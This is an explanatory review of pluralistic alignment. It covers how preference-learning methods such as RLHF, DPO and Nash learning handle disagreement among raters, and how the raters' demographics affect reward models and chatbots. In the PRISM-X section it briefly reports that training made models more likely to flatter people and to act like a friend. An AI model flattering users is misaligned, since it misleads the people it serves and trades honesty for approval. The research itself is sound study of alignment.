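The next table shows several methods applied to the student-aid example with a $\beta$ of 10. It assumes unlimited data and training, and group rewards that match the true utilities.

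| Method | Information needed besides the comparisons | Chance that a low-income student gets grant information | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, DPO or Nash learning | None | 0% | 0.40 |
| Matching the reward model's proportions | None | 42% | 0.45 |
| Maximising the worst-off group's reward | Raters' groups | 45% | 0.45 |
| Maximising the average of all users' rewards | Raters' groups | 100% | 0.52 |
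| A vote by a jury that mirrors the users | Raters' identities | 0% | 0.40 |
| A separate answer for each group | Raters' and users' groups | 100% | 0.60 |

### Repairs that keep raters anonymous

Nash learning has the best general guarantee, but with only two answers it always gives the one that wins more than half of comparisons. Its advantage appears when majority preferences form a cycle, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$. No single score can represent a cycle, but Nash learning can choose among the three answers at random. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. With random choice, two people who ask the same question may get different answers for reasons unrelated to their needs.

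Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the choice. They summarise this with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the answers' mean rewards}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

so a low $r^2$ indicates that hidden differences matter a lot.

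Researchers tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't include these instructions, just as it usually doesn't identify the raters. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value indicated that the raters' goals conflicted.

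A developer can then rank answers cautiously, using a low percentile of each answer's distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Ranking by the first percentile reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Cautious ranking would also favour the grant answer if the model knew the true utilities, since the lowest value anyone gives it is 0.4, compared with 0 for the other answer. But a single pair of answers gives the model only the share of wins, and it can't tell from that which answer's utilities vary more. Too much caution also lets a few people with extreme views veto an answer.

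In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) examine a model that gives each answer a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. They prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these values. For example, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a large $s$ does not by itself show strong disagreement.

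They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether it is better than a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of "yes" labels, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, and 84% of labels put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is about −1, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

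The method improved reward models on four datasets where people or AI judges often disagree. But the extra labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they may not reflect how strongly different people feel. Human raters could supply the labels instead, as long as they all mean roughly the same thing by a good answer.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long raters take to choose as a sign of how strong their preferences are, on the premise that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. It derives an estimate of the average preference from anonymous choices and response times. Response times are easy to collect, but raters may also be slow because an answer is long, they read slowly or they were interrupted.

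### Repairs that distinguish between raters

Gölz and colleagues review an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts raters into clusters with similar preferences and learns a reward model for each cluster. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever cluster is worst off. The method needs several comparisons from each rater, because one comparison gives too little information to sort them.

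In the student-aid example, a chatbot that mentions grants with probability $p$ gives low-income students a utility of $p$ and the others $0.5 - 0.1p$. The lower utility is highest when the two are equal, at about $p = 0.45$. The method stops there because always mentioning grants would lower the other students' utility to 0.4 and make them the worst-off group.

Shirali and colleagues object that preference data cannot show which group is worst off. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. Adding 0.7 to the other students' rewards would make the method mention grants every time, and subtracting 0.5 would make it never mention them. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they recommend the average across users.

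A weakness of the average is that it gives less influence to groups that choose less consistently, because their learned rewards are closer together. Weighting everyone equally is also a policy choice, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF can implement any such weighting if developers can weight labels by who supplied them.

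Learning the average preference requires some information about raters, but not necessarily their identities. Knowing which two comparisons came from the same person is enough to estimate how much preferences vary, and Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to partly correct DPO. To recover the average exactly, they have a representative of every type of user judge each pair of responses, and train only on the pairs where all the representatives agree.

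This works because the odds multiply. Suppose panels of one low-income student and four others judge the two answers, with a $\beta$ of 10. The odds that the low-income student chooses the grant answer are $e^{10}$ to 1, and the odds that each of the others does are $e^{-1}$ to 1. Unanimous panels therefore favour the grant answer by $e^{10-4}$, or about 400, to 1. But only one panel in 190 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any training objective like DPO's that reliably finds the best model has to discard the panels that disagree.

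They tested this on chatbot answers with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO matched the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs after ordinary training and 71.7% after training on unanimous verdicts. The simulation redrew the users' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. A more practical option is to learn a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards and use the result to relabel the data. This uses all the comparisons, but developers have to train and store several models.

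*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces averaging with a vote and needs few comparisons from each rater. Each rater's reward model is a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. When a user makes a request, the system generates several answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models tend to write similar answers, which could otherwise split the vote.

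The system makes the method of combining preferences explicit, so people can inspect and change it. In a test with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could both substantially change the outcome. But rankings again leave out how strongly each rater prefers an answer. With two candidate answers, a jury that mirrors the chatbot's users would vote four to one against grant information. Low-income students would get the answer they prefer only if somebody gave them more than half of the seats.

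Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. Their method learns one model whose answers depend on the user's groups, which can overlap, and it gives every group on a list the same worst-case bound on distortion, $D(\beta)$. The result improves when members of a group agree, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite answer that the limit on training allows.

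A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. When a group is half the size, the method needs twice as many raters overall for the same precision.

The guarantee covers only groups that developers list in advance, and the chatbot needs each user's group membership during both training and use. Many students would not want to disclose their income. If the chatbot guessed instead and mistook a low-income student for a richer one, that student would again hear nothing about grants.

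## Do the demographics of raters change the trained language model?

AI companies have published little about the people whose preferences shape their chatbots. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures from 2022: 40 contractors for a version of GPT-3, and 115 raters for Anthropic's public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The Anthropic dataset has 169,352 comparisons, or almost 1,500 per rater, so one person's tastes can noticeably influence it. It doesn't record who made each choice, so nobody can use it to check whether different groups of raters preferred different answers.

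*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that companies still disclose little about how they train on human feedback, and that the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers or students. Meta has disclosed more about one dataset, which has 3,603 raters from five countries. But Meta released it for research, and it doesn't show who rated answers for the company's products.

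### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether raters' backgrounds matter in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers were all to prompts about gender and came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

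The researchers then used DPO to train seven small language models separately on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

| Groups compared | Difference in how they rated answers | Difference between the trained models |
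|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Training on women's ratings gave toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 27% higher | Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White and Black raters | Black raters' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 44% higher | Training on white raters' ratings gave emotional awareness 0.046 higher |

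The first gap, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did, is a difference in odds. If women agreed that an answer was toxic 50% of the time, men would agree about 45% of the time.

Raters' gender had a small effect on the models' toxicity compared with training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. The groups mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the group differences of 0.046 and 0.049 are more than half of that gain.

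Conservative and Black raters rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Generous rating alone doesn't explain this well, because DPO learns from which of two answers has the higher rating. A group that rated every answer one point higher would produce the same training pairs, unless many answers reached the top of the scale and tied. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or one group's ratings may have been noisier.

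### Group differences or chance?

Raters in the same group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38 among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other four groups. A different sample of women might therefore have produced a noticeably different model.

Ali and colleagues found consistent effects across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people, so the study does not show whether another sample of raters would give the same result. The comparison by race relies on at most 138 Black participants, who rated five answers each. Training models on two randomly chosen sets of raters would show how large a difference arises by chance. Orlikowski and colleagues used random groups for this purpose.

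Scoring by GPT-4o-mini is another weakness. Two experts checked 50 answers, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4o-mini's 85% of the time. The remaining errors matter mainly if they affect some trained models more than others. GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as white liberals would, and models trained on white or liberal raters' choices would then score higher for that reason alone. The experiment would still be evidence that the groups want different things, but not that one group's ratings make a better model. Raters from both groups could settle this by judging answers from both models.

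The seven models also differ from commercial chatbots. Their makers had removed or omitted the usual safety training, and a model that already avoids toxic answers would have less room to change. They are small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and two of them scored about 24% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

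Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining the toxicity ratings. About three people had rated each of the 1,761 answers.

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

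They conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting does, and suggest that disagreement between raters may be an essential safety signal. Keeping every rating also provides three times as much data, but the extra data explains little of the difference in toxicity. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as majority voting does.

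But averaging also discards the disagreement, so preserving disagreement doesn't explain the result either. A more likely explanation is that majority voting is a noisy way to combine three ratings on a five-point scale. If the raters choose 1, 2 and 5, no answer has a majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the recorded label could be any of the three, whereas the average rounds to 3. This would also explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater's answer. Unanimous answers probably gave a poor result because there were so few of them.

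These tests measured toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, not whether people from any group preferred the model. A method could reduce toxicity and still fail to reflect a minority's preferences. The training algorithm also had a large effect. Training models on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159 with DPO, but by only 0.020 with GRPO, another common algorithm.

### Different raters, different favourite models

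Raters also influence which finished model a company releases. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening messages, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a sliding scale.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since random samples of 100 participants were enough to reshuffle the top ten. People in different places may also have raised different subjects, and some models did much better on controversial topics than in ordinary conversation.

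The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random from a representative US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. They repeated this with groups of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

When a single group chose the model, everyone else tended to be worse off. When 100 white people chose, the average rating across the whole sample was, if anything, higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. A panel of ten was also more likely than a panel of 100 to choose a model that people disliked.

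No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the models on screen (usually four). Kirk and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings, so the experiment shows how raters affect the choice between models rather than what a model learns.

### Training a model for each person

If people want different things, a model trained on one person's choices should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting the PRISM participants back after two years. The 530 who returned talked to four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which.

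The first version was trained on the pooled PRISM ratings with DPO. Training the second also produced a short numerical code for each participant, based on that person's ratings. The model received this code along with the participant's messages. The third version received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the original model.

| Version | Share of trials in which people preferred its first answer | Rating after a full conversation, compared with the original |
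|---|---|---|
| Personal code and training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Personal training raised ratings by only about 1.5 points out of 100 over pooled training. Participants said they would pay about 10 cents a week more for personal training.

The written descriptions did worst when they contained only demographics, with an average rating of 52. Descriptions that also summarised the person's past preferences averaged 59, and personal training averaged 65. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics are a poor predictor of what an individual wants. But the models given descriptions also wrote shorter answers, which accounts for much of their low rating, and the researchers did not look for the best wording for the descriptions.

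The small gain from personal training suggests that much of what people reward is common to most of them, including length. The odds that a participant would choose a first answer rose by 57% for every extra 100 characters, and both trained versions wrote longer answers than the original. Training also made the models more likely to flatter people and to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects.

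The experiment may understate how much people's differences matter. The pooled model had already learned from the same 530 people, so all their groups were represented in its training data. PRISM also has a median of only 19 comparisons per person. A fairer test of whether a group's absence matters would train the pooled model without that group's ratings, then ask its members to judge the result.

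### When the candidate answers are too alike

PRISM may also have been limited by the answers its participants could choose from. A rater can express a preference only if the available answers differ in a way that matters to them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and all four candidate answers offer secular comfort. A religious rater and an atheist will both pick the best-written one, so the data won't show that they wanted different things.

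Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the answers to reflect different values, such as traditional versus secular ones, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading language models answered the same requests in English, almost all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

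Developers usually collect candidate answers by running one or more models several times. Only 15% of sets of four answers collected this way contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably raise these percentages.

As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. For 1,000 requests, this gives 600 chances to learn whether a rater prefers a traditional answer, up from 150.

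To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rater and told it to prefer answers that expressed a particular value. When it chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, training barely changed the resulting model's values. When it chose between the more varied answers, the trained model expressed the preferred value more strongly than the original model did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, the test shows that a model can learn the preferred value from the varied answers, but not that people with traditional values would like the model. They might find its traditional answers a caricature, since the same kind of model wrote them.

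This could help explain why personal training achieved so little in PRISM-X. When all the candidate answers are secular, raters' choices can show a preference for longer answers but not for religious ones. More varied candidates would also change the outcome of pooled training, because an answer's Borda count depends on which answers it is compared with.

Meta used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, the dataset with 3,603 raters. It has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and it records which rater made each choice. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement between raters directly.

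### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Reward models sit between the raters and the chatbot, so Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for raters' influence there. Elle gave seven open reward models questions from US opinion surveys, together with each possible answer. If $r(q,c)$ is the reward for answer $c$ to question $q$, the reward model's opinion is the set of shares

$$\Pr(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

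Elle scored how closely these shares matched the answers of people in 60 demographic groups, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

The overall match depended mostly on the reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from PRISM. But the reward models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, and it was higher for income groups (0.91) than for ethnic groups (0.30). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matches.

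The order may reflect the method more than any leanings in the reward models. If a reward model gives similar rewards to every answer, its shares will be nearly equal, and it will best match whichever groups are most divided. On a question with two answers, a reward model that splits 50 to 50 scores 0.95 against a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.60 against a group that splits 90 to 10. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than members of most groups do, so they would poorly match any model with nearly equal shares. This would also help reconcile Elle's results with the secular, self-expressive answers that Zhang and colleagues found in chatbots.

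Elle also prompted the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This barely changed the results, and most of the models matched the group better without the instruction. A developer therefore cannot count on a prompt to correct a reward model's bias.

The study can't show whether any of these opinions came from the raters. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and the opinions may come from that text. Training the same reward model on different groups' choices would separate the two sources. Most of Elle's data date from late 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

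### Replacing raters with AI

Developers increasingly get preference labels from language models because models cost much less than human raters. A developer can describe a person to the model and ask which answer that person would choose, so in theory they could build a perfectly balanced panel.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict real people's preferences. They gave it each participant's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI, then asked it to rank the four versions of Llama as that person would. Its overall ranking was very close to the human one. But even when it could read a participant's conversations, it identified their favourite version only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

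GPT-4o did worse when it also had to conduct the conversations, identifying the favourite only 32% of the time. In these trials, it ranked the first version it saw as the best 45% of the time and the last version only 7% of the time, although the order was random. Its conversations were also less varied than people's, and it seldom raised subjects on which groups are likely to disagree, such as abortion or immigration. Newer models may imitate people better.

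An AI rater can match people's overall preferences and still be seriously wrong about groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer answer A. An AI rater that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A, so a developer who checked only the total would miss the error.

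Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, measured how much the quality of AI labels varies from person to person. Their people were fictional profiles with computer-generated preferences, in collections named after world regions. If $\hat p$ is the labelling model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers one answer, and $Y$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, the quality of that person's labels is

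$$U = 1 - \text{average of } (\hat p - Y)^2$$

In the four main collections, the average quality of the AI labels was 0.81 to 0.82, and the average for the worst-served tenth of people was 0.77 to 0.78. A labeller that always answers "50%" scores 0.75, so the AI labels were 0.06 to 0.07 better than guessing on average, but only 0.02 to 0.03 better for the worst-served tenth. Chance must explain some of that difference, since some people would score lower than others even if the labels served everyone equally well.

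Ding and colleagues propose spending a limited budget on human labels where they would help most. Other language models estimate the likely error $s$ in each AI label. The value of replacing that label with a human one is then roughly proportional to

$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $w$ is the priority that the developer gives the person, and a lower $\rho$ gives more weight to people with poor labels. With $\rho = -5$, correcting the same error is worth about 26% more for someone whose labels have a quality of 0.77 than for someone at 0.82.

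In their tests, collecting true labels for 20% of comparisons achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that collecting them for every comparison would have brought. Collecting labels where the AI rater was least certain achieved only 40% to 49%. However, the absolute gains were small, and the true labels came from the same computer-generated preferences.

Favouring some people can lower label quality for others. In one comparison, the researchers switched from equal treatment to a setting that favoured both a chosen tenth of people and those with poor labels. Label quality rose by about four percentage points for the chosen tenth, but the average fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. In most of the collections, label quality also fell slightly for the worst-served tenth.

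Developers can also ask a model to judge answers against written principles instead of imitating particular people, as Anthropic does in a method called Constitutional AI. But someone still has to interpret the principles. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants had asked of AI in their own words, truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Some participants meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Participants disagreed outright about other principles, such as whether a chatbot should seem human. The researchers found only one public consultation on such principles, and it was limited to people in the US.
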